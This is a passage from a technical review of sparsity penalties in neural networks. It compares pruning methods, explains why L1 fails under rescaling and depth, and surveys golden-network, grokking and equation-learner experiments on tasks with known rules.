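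Gao and colleagues also tested the gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language task. Under a strong penalty, the networks often shut all their gates and stopped learning, so the researchers stopped penalising the number of open gates once it fell below a fixed minimum. Even then, at every sparsity level, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights.

### How the methods compare

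Barth and von Petersenn compared their methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using two standard image networks. Compression is the original number of weights divided by the number left. The change in error is in percentage points, relative to the same network without a penalty.

| Method | CIFAR-10 compression | CIFAR-10 change in error | ImageNet compression | ImageNet change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
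| Smooth count | 82× | −0.89 | 8.0× | −1.2 |
| Relaxed L1 | 71× | −0.73 | 6.8× | +1.1 |
| PMMP | 34× | +3.88 | 3.5× | +1.5 |
| Highest compression among earlier methods listed | 56× | −0.01 | 4.0× | +0.4 |

With the smooth count, the CIFAR-10 network kept about 1.2% of its weights and made fewer errors than the full network. The ImageNet result is less impressive because the full network was only 72% accurate. Gale and colleagues got 76.69% from the same type of network without pruning, and 76.52% after magnitude pruning to a fifth of its weights. Barth and von Petersenn's network reached about 73% after eightfold compression. It kept fewer weights, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but at least some of its improvement on ImageNet probably comes from the full network's low accuracy. Several of the earlier methods in the ImageNet comparison also remove whole channels, which is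 harder than removing scattered weights.

These methods add little training time. When Barth and von Petersenn trained a language model with 308 million parameters, relaxed L1 increased the time per pass through their largest data set by about 7%, the smooth count by about 9% and PMMP by about 28%. These methods still train the full network, so they save computation only when the finished network is used.

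Simple methods also did well in earlier work. Gale and colleagues ran more than 4,000 experiments on two large tasks, English-to-German translation and ImageNet classification. They compared gradual magnitude pruning with gates and with variational dropout, which learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and deletes the noisiest ones. In translation, gates and variational dropout did slightly better when a moderate share of the weights was zero, but magnitude pruning did better when most were. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast as gates and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout.

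In hundreds of runs on ImageNet, networks trained with the gates either kept all their weights or did no better than guessing. Variational dropout initially matched or beat magnitude pruning there, partly because it learned to keep more weights in the first and last layers. When Gale and colleagues manually pruned those layers less and trained for longer, magnitude pruning did better except at the highest levels of sparsity.

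In large language models, plain magnitude pruning does much worse. Recent comparisons prune a finished model with little or no further training, so the remaining weights can't adjust. Two widely used alternatives, Wanda and SparseGPT, take the inputs into account. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, which addresses the problem with the 0.1 weight above. SparseGPT estimates how each deletion changes a layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

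*The Unseen Frontier* (2025) evaluated a language model on seven reasoning and question-answering tests after deleting 50% or 60% of its weights. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) pruned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by deleting two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster. It also measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average number of bits needed to encode each piece of text.

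| Method | *The Unseen Frontier*, 50% deleted: average score | 60% deleted: average score | *The Sparsity Whisperer*, 50% deleted: average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 63.0 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 2.64 |
| Magnitude | 52.9 | 43.9 | 39.3 | 1,089 |
| Wanda | 60.1 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 7.84 |
| SparseGPT | 60.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 6.78 |

Magnitude pruning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's loss from 1.4 to 10.1 bits per piece of text, while SparseGPT raised it to 2.8. ADMM, which didn't help PMMP, does well in this setting. ALPS, a pruning method based on ADMM, averaged 58.6 with 60% of the weights deleted. Even the best of these methods made the models noticeably worse, unlike the compressed CIFAR-10 network. Part of the difference is that these models had weights removed after training, whereas the CIFAR-10 network was trained under a penalty and then had time to recover.

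### Why start with a large network?

A small network trained from the start usually ends up worse than a large network reduced to the same size during training, though it takes less computation to train. Barth and von Petersenn saw this in language models trained on Wikipedia text, but the gap was small in one of their comparisons.

One reason is that training can choose which of a large network's weights are nonzero to suit the data. If 10,000 of a million possible weights are nonzero, they can be arranged in about 2^80,800 ways, whereas a small dense network with 10,000 weights has only one arrangement. Gao and colleagues found that with the number of nonzero weights held constant, their models got better as the total number of weights grew. Comparing networks at equal L0 favours the large one, however, because L0 leaves out the information needed to specify which weights are nonzero, about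 8 bits for each. If the values also take 8 bits each, the large network's description is about twice as long as that of a small dense network with the same L0.

The arrangement of zeros is only part of the explanation. Gale and colleagues trained new networks that started with the final patterns of zeros found by magnitude pruning. These networks did worse than the pruned ones, and the gap widened as the share of zeros increased. Doubling the number of training steps narrowed the gap but did not close it. Giving the new networks the same starting weights as the original ones didn't close it either, although Frankle and Carbin had earlier found that this worked on small image tasks. So the large network must also help training find good values for the weights it keeps.

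Part of this may be luck in the starting values. Suppose each unit has a 1% chance of starting close enough to a useful feature to learn it. A layer with 8 units then has about an 8% chance of learning the feature, and a layer with 500 has about a 99% chance. Once a unit has learned the feature, a penalty can remove the others. Barth and von Petersenn suggest a related explanation, that larger networks have better-connected low-loss regions, which makes it easier for gradient descent to move from one solution to a better one.

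Starting with a large network may also make it harder to learn rules. While the network is still dense and the penalty weak, it can memorise individual cases, which the penalty then has to remove. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise, so a penalty that becomes strong early enough might avoid most of this memorisation. If it becomes strong too early, it may delete weights before they become useful.

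## Where does the L1 penalty fail in neural networks?

In a linear model whose features are on the same scale, the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters, so penalising size is a reasonable substitute for penalising the number of nonzero weights. A neural network can often compute the same function with larger or smaller weights. These versions have the same number of nonzero weights but different L1 norms, so the L1 penalty depends on which one training reaches.

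### The same function with smaller weights

A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 passes on 6x for a positive input x. With weights of 0.2 and 30, it also passes on 6x. The L0 norm is still 2, but the L1 norm rises from 5 to 30.2.

If the L1 penalty covers only one of two weights that are multiplied together, training can shrink that weight without limit and enlarge the other to compensate. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for this reason, the training objective of a purely linear network with an L1 penalty on every second layer has no minimum. Dividing the penalised layers by 1,000 and multiplying the others by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged and cuts the penalty to a thousandth. A dense network with the best possible fit can therefore have a penalty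 arbitrarily close to zero.

Normalisation layers cause the same problem even when the penalty covers every weight. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts the mean of a unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. If all the unit's incoming weights are 100 times smaller, the standard deviation is also 100 times smaller, and the division cancels the change. The weights (3, 0, −0.5, 0) and (0.03, 0, −0.005, 0) then compute the same function, with L1 norms of 3.5 and 0.035. Dense weights can shrink in the same way, so at a small enough scale L1 hardly distinguishes them from sparse ones. With layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, the output stays the same if the whole weight matrix changes scale, but not if only one unit's weights do, according to *Layer Normalization* (2016).

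Shrinking the weights also makes the penalty weaker relative to the training loss. If the weights become 100 times smaller but the network computes the same function, a change of 0.001 in a weight has the same effect as a change of 0.1 did before. The training loss is then 100 times steeper, while the slope of the L1 penalty is still λ. The penalty's effective strength can therefore differ between layers with the same λ, depending on how small their weights have become. For the same reason, a weight of 0.005 in front of a normalisation layer may matter more than a weight of 0.5 elsewhere, so deleting every weight below a single threshold is risky.

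Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the trainable factors in batch normalisation instead. Batch normalisation normalises the values of each channel (a group of values that one filter computes), then multiplies them by that channel's factor. Because all channels have the same scale before this multiplication, the sizes of the factors are comparable. The method applies soft thresholding to the factors and removes the channels whose factor reaches zero. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it still lacks a strong theoretical guarantee.

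Another remedy is a penalty that ignores scale, as L0 does. *DeepHoyer* (2019) builds one from the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. In its squared form, this is

(Σ|wᵢ|)² / Σwᵢ²

The squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm equals k for k nonzero weights of equal size, and it never exceeds the number of nonzero weights. For the weights (3, 0, −0.5, 0) the ratio is 12.25/9.25 = 1.32, and dividing every weight by 100 doesn't change it. *A Novel Sparse Regularizer* (2023) points out that a scale-invariant penalty needn't shrink the weights and doesn't conflict with batch normalisation. Unlike the L1 penalty, the ratio is not convex.

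### The penalty changes with depth

When a signal passes through two weights in a row, only their product p affects the output. For example, the pairs (9, 1), (4.5, 2) and (3, 3) all have the product 9, but their L1 norms are 10, 6.5 and 6, and their L2 penalties are 82, 24.25 and 18. Both penalties are lowest when the weights have equal magnitude, so the smallest L1 norm for a product p is 2√|p| and the smallest L2 penalty is 2|p|.

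An L2 penalty on two layers acts like an L1 penalty on the product of their weights, and an L1 penalty on two layers acts like a square-root penalty on that product. For D weights in a row whose product is p, the smallest possible penalty is D|p|^(1/D) under L1 and D|p|^(2/D) under L2.

| Product p | L1, one weight | L1, two weights | L1, three weights | L2, one weight | L2, two weights | L2, three weights |
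|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 13.9 | 10,000 | 200 | 64.6 |

As the chain gets longer, both penalties depend less on the size of p and more on whether p is zero, so they act more like a count of nonzero products. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) uses this effect by replacing each weight with a product of several factors and training them with ordinary weight decay, which makes many of the products zero. The formulas are only a guide outside a single chain, because one weight in a wide network usually belongs to many paths.

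Depth also reduces shrinkage. With a training loss of ½(p − 3)² and λ = 1, p ends at 2 if it is a single weight under L1, and at 2.35 if it is the product of two weights, each under L1. *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization, and automated model discovery* (2023) compared L1 with an explicit square-root penalty in a small network whose nonzero weights determine the terms of a formula. L1 needed a larger λ to reach similar sparsity, which could pull the solution further from the best fit.

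But the square root brings back local minima that are worse than the best solution. L1 was attractive in linear models mainly because it didn't create them. If the loss is ½(p − 2)² instead, a single weight always ends at 1. The product of two weights has a local minimum at p = 1, where the loss plus penalty is 2.5, and a better one at p = 0, where it is 2. Gradient descent may stop at either, depending on where it starts.

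The same λ also penalises different routes through a network differently. Many networks have skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, so a signal might travel through either one weight or two. Under L1, the single weight has the smaller penalty if the route's overall strength (the product of its weights) is below 4, and the pair has the smaller penalty above that. Under L0, the single weight always has the smaller penalty, at 1 against 2. L1 can therefore favour the longer route for strong effects, even though it uses more nonzero weights.

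The same effect occurs with weight decay. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a layer can become more complex without increasing the penalty much, because the other layers can absorb part of the change in scale. In a three-layer chain, a signal becomes 100 times stronger if each weight grows by a factor of only about 4.6.

In some networks, though, penalising the size of the weights and biases does produce a sparse function. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, studied ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each hidden unit adds at most one kink. If the penalty leaves out the biases (the constants that units add to their sums), its smallest value for a given graph is proportional to the total change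 in slope. One kink that raises the slope by 2 then has the same penalty as two kinks that raise it by 1 each, so the best fit need not be sparse. Including the biases multiplies the penalty for a kink at position x by √(1 + x²). A single kink at 0 then has a penalty of 2, while two half-size kinks at −1 and 1 have a total penalty of 2.83. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the exact fit with the smallest norm is then unique and has few kinks. Whether a penalty on size gives a sparse function can therefore depend on whether it includes the biases, which many training set-ups treat as optional.

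### A counter that leaks

Shrinkage causes a different kind of failure, because some rules work only if a weight has one exact value. For example, the counter for strings of a's followed by b's multiplies the running count h by 1 at each step, then adds 1 for an a or subtracts 1 for a b. The string should end when h is back at zero or below. If shrinkage lowers the multiplier to 0.99, h becomes 0.99h + 1 for each a and 0.99h − 1 for each b.

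| Number of a's | The b at which h returns to zero or below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5th |
| 10 | 10th |
| 11 | 10th |
| 20 | 17th |
| 100 | 49th |
| 1,000 | 69th |

The leaky counter is right on every length up to 10 and wrong from 11 onwards. h stays below 100 no matter how many a's the counter reads, so it never requires more than 69 b's.

If the training strings stop at n = 10 and the output depends only on whether h is above zero, the leak doesn't raise the training loss. It reduces the L1 penalty by 0.01λ, so for any positive λ it lowers the sum of the training loss and the penalty. The penalty would push the multiplier down to about 0.989, where the network starts to make errors on the longest training strings. L1 also shrinks the steps of +1 and −1, but that is harmless as long as they stay equal and opposite.

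The L0 penalty is the same for a multiplier of 1 as for one of 0.99, so it neither causes nor repairs a leak. A description-length penalty that counts the bits needed to write each weight as a fraction favours the exact value, 1. In the encoding used in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), 1/1 takes 7 bits and 99/100 takes 31.

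Networks can end up with leaky counters without any penalty. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) proved which conditions are necessary and sufficient for exact counting in a linear recurrent network with one unit. The networks they trained in the standard way on a bracket-matching task generally did not meet these conditions. L1 adds to this problem because the training data do little to determine whether a multiplier should be 1 or 0.99, and L1 always favours the lower number.

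### An LSTM that counts exactly

Lan and colleagues tested this on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. One gate multiplies the old memory at each step, like the 0.99 above. This gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, so in theory it can approach 1 but never reach it. A sum of 4.6 gives a gate of 0.99, and a sum of 13.8 gives 0.999999. Accurate counting in an LSTM therefore requires large weights, which L1 and L2 both penalise. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), the gates of normally trained LSTMs rarely got that close to 1, and the networks didn't count exactly.

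Lan and colleagues built an LSTM by hand with three memory cells and gate weights of 127 or 254, which make the gates effectively 1 or 0. The LSTM keeps the number of unmatched a's in one memory cell, and it correctly handled every string of a's and b's up to n = 1,500. A network like this, built or found in advance to solve a task exactly, is called a golden network.

The comparison LSTMs were the same size and were trained in 3,360 configurations, which varied the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty (none, L1 or L2), dropout and early stopping (ending training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving). The network with the lowest held-out loss had no penalty. It was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it gave too much probability to ending the string one b early, because its count had drifted.

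Lan and colleagues then asked which network each training objective would favour. They computed the objective at 2,601 points on a plane through each network's parameter space and recorded the lowest value. These are the results with λ = 0.1, the smallest value they tried:

| Objective | Golden network | Best trained network | Best network without early stopping or a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
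| With L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

L1 penalises the exact network about 15 times as heavily as the trained ones, and L2 penalises it hundreds of times as heavily. The network trained without early stopping has both a lower training loss and a much smaller L1 norm than the exact network, so its L1-regularised loss is lower for every λ.

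The golden network has a larger L1 norm than the trained networks partly because of how Lan and colleagues built it. Gate weights of about 20 would leak only about two parts in a billion per step and would cut its L1 norm roughly sixfold, but the norm would still be more than twice those of the trained networks. Among the points on the plane they examined, only the description-length objective had its lowest value at the golden network. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that better optima could exist elsewhere under any of the objectives.

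### Six languages, starting from the exact rule

Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six formal languages, each a set of strings with exact rules:

- a's followed by equally many b's, which requires one counter
- a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, which requires two counters
- matched brackets, which require one counter
- matched brackets of two types, which require a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first
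- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), which also require a stack
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

Training for each language started from a golden network. A good objective should keep that network or replace it with one at least as good. The networks are recurrent, but their units can be connected in any pattern and can use different output functions.

A description-length penalty has no useful gradient, so two of the three experiments used a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly picks two networks at random from a population and replaces the worse one with a randomly altered copy of the better one. The worse network is the one with the higher sum of the penalty and the number of bits needed to encode about 500 training strings. Alterations could add or remove units and connections in the architecture search, but could change only weights and biases in the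 weights-only search. In runs without a penalty, the network's description could be at most three times as long as the golden network's.

The test set contained all strings of a language up to some length, weighted by their true probabilities. The test gap is the percentage by which the number of bits a network needs to encode this set exceeds the minimum.

| Language | Architecture search: MDL | Architecture search: L1 | Architecture search: no penalty | Weights only: MDL | Weights only: L1 | Weights only: no penalty |
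|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brackets | 0.1 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Two types of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 21.3 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 39.4 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 38.4 |

L1 never matched the description-length penalty, but it usually did much better than no penalty. L2 did worse than L1 on all six languages in the architecture search and on four of the six in the weights-only search.

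Under L1, the genetic algorithm overfitted. For matched brackets, it replaced the golden network, which has four nonzero weights and an L1 norm of 7, with a network whose L1 norm was 25.6. This increased the penalty by 18.6 but saved 56.3 bits on the training strings, so the total fell, assuming that the penalty has no multiplier λ, as in the formula that Abudy and colleagues give. Under MDL, the same change would have raised the total substantially, because the network's description grew from 113 bits to 753. With λ above about 3, the golden network would also have scored better under L1.

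On the English fragment, no λ could have made L1 prefer the golden network. The network that L1 selected in the weights-only search had a smaller norm (27.7 against 49.0) and needed fewer bits for the training strings, yet its test gap was 12.7%. Rescaling partly explains this. The golden network has many units that output 1 for any positive input and 0 otherwise, and shrinking such a unit's incoming weights and bias together doesn't change its output. An exact network with a smaller L1 norm therefore exists, but the search would have to make several matching changes to find it.

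### Gradient descent from the exact rule

The third experiment used gradient descent, with λ = 1 and 1,000 passes through the data. Gradient descent needs output functions with slopes, so Abudy and colleagues could run it on only three languages, with different golden networks. These are the test gaps in percent:

| Language | Golden network | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
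| a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Here L1 did worse than no penalty on all three languages, for the opposite reason to the genetic search. L1 raised the training loss. On matched brackets, the L1 norm fell only from 20.75 to 20.06, while the training strings took 17 more bits to encode. This result makes sense only if the loss was averaged over strings or symbols. In that case, λ = 1 was hundreds of times stronger than in the genetic search, and the experiment shows the damage from a heavy penalty. Abudy and colleagues tried no other value, and a smaller λ might have done little harm.

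The run may also have been too short to show L1's eventual effect. With its optimiser and learning rate, a weight typically moves by at most 0.0001 per update. If each pass through the data was a single update, no weight could have moved much more than 0.1 in total.

Training can move a network away from an exact solution even without an L1 penalty. In *The Automaton Underneath* (2026), a recurrent network tracked its state exactly by reflecting a vector at each symbol. A second route, whose weights all started at zero, could also add to the vector. Training on the ordinary loss, with no sparsity penalty, made these weights grow and moved the network away from the exact solution. Networks without the second route stayed exact, and setting its weights back to zero after training restored the exact solution. Here a sparsity penalty would at least push towards the exact solution, because that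 solution has more zeros.

### How much the golden-network results prove

Abudy's master's thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), reports the same experiments four months later with the same numbers. Every result comes from a single random seed, both for the training strings and for the search. A difference such as 0.1 against 0.2 could therefore be chance, though one such as 12.7 against 0.8 is less likely to be.

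The choice of golden networks favours MDL. Three come from *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), which found them by minimising description length, and a fourth comes from a similar search, so it's not very surprising that an MDL objective keeps them. Abudy and colleagues built the networks for nested sums and the English fragment by hand, which makes those two languages a fairer test. In the architecture search, MDL cut the nested-sums network from 967 bits to 431 without worsening its test result. It cut the English network from 870 bits to 414, but the smaller network gave probability zero to some correct symbols and had a test gap of 2.0%.

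The test gap can also hide a complete failure on long strings. Abudy and colleagues replaced any probability of zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so a correct symbol that the network had ruled out adds 33 bits to the loss instead of making it infinite. In the first language, only 0.08% of strings have n above 20, so a network that ruled out one correct symbol in every such string would have a test gap of 0.9%. In the architecture search, the L1 network for this language had a gap of only 0.2%, and it did rule out some correct symbols. The tests for the two bracket languages used strings of at most 10 symbols, while the training strings could have up to 200, so these tests show little about longer strings.

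The tasks are also very small. Abudy expects MDL to help transformers too, but did not test this. The genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per run, while the gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Scaling up would therefore need a version of the MDL penalty that gradient descent can optimise.

None of the experiments included an L0 penalty, but the published norms allow a partial estimate of its effect. The ratio from *DeepHoyer*, the squared L1 norm divided by the sum of squares, can't exceed the number of nonzero weights. It is 20.8 for the bracket network that L1 selected in the architecture search, so that network has at least 21 nonzero weights, compared with four in the golden network. Adding 17 or more weights to save 56.3 bits increases the total loss under any L0 penalty above 3.3 bits per weight, and the two-part code suggested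 a penalty of about 17 bits per weight. L0 would therefore have ranked the golden network above this one, though the search might have found some other network that beat both.

In the weights-only search, L0 would probably have helped much less. The connections were fixed, so the network couldn't have more nonzero weights than the golden network and could overfit only by changing the weights' values. L0 doesn't penalise such changes, however many digits they add. It would have rewarded deleting a weight but otherwise left the search with no penalty, and runs without a penalty had test gaps of about 20% or more on the three hardest languages.

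## Do sparse networks find the rule on tasks where the rule is known?

The golden-network experiments started training from an exact rule, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights and has to find one. To test whether a penalty helps training find the rule, researchers use tasks where they already know it, such as clock arithmetic, physical formulas, artificial languages and small decisions in computer code. They can then test the trained network on cases where the rule and its alternatives give different answers, and sometimes read the rule off the weights.

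### Modular addition with wrong labels

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, the count restarts from zero at 97, so 60 + 50 = 13. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. Networks trained on some of these pairs often show grokking, which means they quickly fit every training pair but do badly on the rest. Their test accuracy jumps much later, sometimes to 100%.

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made this task harder by giving random labels to 35% of the training pairs (about 1,650 of 4,700). Their network had two layers of weights and 500 hidden units, and it trained on half of all pairs. Without any regulariser, it reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the random ones, and still got nearly every test pair right, so it had both learned the rule and memorised the exceptions.

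Different units did the two jobs. The known solution to modular addition uses waves. Each unit's weights rise and fall regularly as the input number goes from 0 to 96, at a frequency that can differ from unit to unit. For the sum m + n and a candidate answer q, the network's score is close to the average of

cos(2πk(m + n − q)/97)

over the units' frequencies k. If q is the right answer, every cosine is 1. Otherwise the cosines mostly cancel. Doshi and colleagues scored every unit by how regular its waves were and found two groups. When they deleted units starting with the least regular, accuracy on the random labels fell and test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most regular, test accuracy fell and the network kept its memorised labels.

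Weight decay changed the balance between the groups. At a strength of 15, training accuracy settled near 65% and test accuracy at 100%, so the network was giving the correct sum for the mislabelled pairs. At a strength of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

Weight decay did this without making the network's parameters sparse. It turned the memorising units into periodic ones instead of deleting them. Each periodic unit has 97 weights for the first number, 97 for the second and 97 for the answer, practically all nonzero, so 500 units have 145,500 weights. A ReLU network that stored the 4,700 training pairs one by one would need only four nonzero parameters per pair (two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight), or about 18,800. The L0 penalty would therefore be lower for memorising the pairs than for the periodic solution, unless that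 solution could work with fewer than 65 units. The periodic solution is simple only when its weights are described by their frequencies, just as a rule that uses one feature looks dense after its inputs are rotated.

### What L1 does that weight decay does not

Most research on grokking uses weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced it with other penalties, including L1. A network trained on 40% of the pairs in the 97-hour task, with correct labels, grokked under L1 much as it did under weight decay. The sum of squared weights grew during the L1 runs even though the networks generalised, so grokking doesn't require that sum to fall.

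They also proved a theorem about the delay. Under a weak penalty, the network first fits the training data without moving far from its starting weights. Once the training loss is close to its minimum and nearly flat, only the penalty still moves the weights, at a speed proportional to the learning rate times λ. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/(learning rate × λ). This fits well with measurements in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), where a tenfold increase in weight decay cut a network's average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000.

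This slow drift leads to the rule only if the rule has the lowest penalty among the solutions that fit. To show this, Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model with 100 features, of which 5 mattered, on 30 observations. Infinitely many weight settings fit the 30 observations exactly. Under L1, the training error soon fell to a millionth, but the weights reached their true values only much later. The learning rate was 0.1 and λ was 0.00001, so the penalty moved each weight by a millionth per step, and removing a wrong weight of 0.1 takes about 100,000 such steps.

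When there are fewer observations than weights, weight decay can't recover sparse true weights, however long it runs. Suppose the only observation is 2w₁ + w₂ = 4 and the true weights are (2, 0). Of all exact fits, (2, 0) has the lowest L1 norm, but weight decay moves towards (1.6, 0.8), which has the lowest sum of squares and no zero weights. In general, the L2 solution misses any part of the true weights that the observations don't measure. With 30 random observations of 100 weights, that part makes up about 70% of the true weights' sum of squares.

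In some weight-decay runs that started from large weights, the test error dropped suddenly because the weights shrank, but the network was still far from the right solution. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". Weight decay had made the wrong weights smaller but hadn't reduced their number.

With a strong L1 penalty, the error stopped falling too early, or the weights oscillated without fitting the data. Depth could also replace the penalty. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight as a product of several factors and started from small values, plain gradient descent found the sparse solution without L1.

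L1 doesn't always produce grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues consistently failed to get it with L1 in transformers, and suggests a reason. A network that already fits its training data can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors reduce the gradients to zero and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by pulling larger weights toward zero more strongly, whereas L1 pulls on every weight with the same force, which may be too weak when the weights are large.

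### A few units take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied a task with a sparse rule. Each input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The three positions are the same for every string, but the network has to learn which they are. There are 9,880 possible triples, so specifying the right one takes about 13 bits, while storing the labels of the 1,000 training strings takes 1,000 bits.

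The network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained with weight decay. To measure how many units mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. As test accuracy jumped to 100%, the number of units that mattered fell by orders of magnitude, ending at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in five runs. The weights into these few units had started to grow rapidly just before the jump, while most of the others shrank towards zero.

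Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork displaces a dense one. The dense subnetwork did more than look up memorised answers. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer's accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result.

Nor was the final network the sparsest one possible. Eight units are enough to give each combination of the three values its own unit, and six are enough with a cleverer arrangement. But four will also do. If X is the sum of the three values, their product is

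1 + 2 × ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

This hand-built network has 17 nonzero parameters, compared with 30 for the six-unit version and 40 for the eight-unit one. None of the five runs found it. An L0 penalty would have favoured it, but the runs used weight decay, which doesn't count parameters, so they are weak evidence of what L0 training would find.

These experiments show that sparsity and generalisation happen together, but not that sparsity causes generalisation. Weight decay could be causing both. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which takes its data from a simple model of a magnet, the network became sparser as it grokked, and without weight decay it did neither. However, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports networks that grokked on modular addition without weight decay and still ended up using few frequencies.

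The effect of the penalty also depends heavily on its strength. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of about 12,000 parameters was trained to add on a clock with 10 hours. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.

### Networks that learn formulas

With modular addition, researchers had to work out the rule from thousands of weights. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) designed a network, the equation learner, whose weights can be rewritten as a formula. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, as usual, then passes some of the sums through functions such as the sine and multiplies others together in pairs.

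Training has three phases:

1. Train without a penalty, so that the weights can move towards a good fit before anything pulls them to zero.
2. Add an L1 penalty, which shrinks the weights that the formula doesn't need.
3. Remove the penalty, set the tiny weights to zero and keep them there while the others continue to train.

Phases 2 and 3 amount to relaxed L1. If few enough weights are left, one can write the network as a formula by substituting each layer into the next. For example, if a sine unit takes the first input with a weight of 2, another unit passes on the second input unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the two, the network computes y = x₂ sin(2x₁) with five nonzero weights.

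If that is the true formula, it also holds outside the range of the training data. Martius and Lampert reported that their method often found the true formula. In 2018 Sahoo and colleagues added division to the available operations and tested the result on four formulas in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018). These are the errors outside the training range:

| Formula | Hidden layers needed | Original equation learner | With division |
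|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F-2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| F-3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| F-4 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

Every method tested, including an ordinary network, predicted well inside the training range, so a test limited to that range would not have shown the difference between them. Only Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas directly, and the version with division extrapolated well in all cases.

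Sahoo and colleagues used 40 data points from outside the training range to choose among trained networks. With these points, their method always identified F-3 correctly but identified F-4 only about half the time. The success rates therefore don't show how well sparsity and a good fit would work without out-of-distribution data.

The choice of operations matters as well as the penalty. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so it can only continue in a straight line once it is far enough from its training data, while a network with a sine unit can keep oscillating. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) gives an example from string theory, predicting the logarithm of the number of ways to divide up certain geometric shapes. In the three size groups beyond the training range, the true average rose from 10.88 to 11.76 to 12.64, while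 an ordinary network predicted 10.32, 10.75 and 11.09. Its predictions were levelling off, and in the last group it underestimated the count by a factor of nearly five. An equation learner extrapolated much better.

Even a successful equation learner may not give a unique formula. In a toy example from *Learning and Extrapolation of Robotic Skills using Task-Parameterized Equation Learner Networks* (2022), the learned equation had the same kinds of trigonometric functions as the true one but different constants inside them. Rewriting sines as shifted cosines removes part of the difference. Counting parameters can't determine which of two equally long ways of writing the same function is better.

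Equation learners are probably the clearest success for L1 on known rules, but they start with a large advantage because their designers supply the right building blocks and the rule needs only a few of them. Bergamin and colleagues use L0 instead of L1 in networks that they convert into logical rules, and the design of those networks helps in a similar way.

### When the data fit two rules

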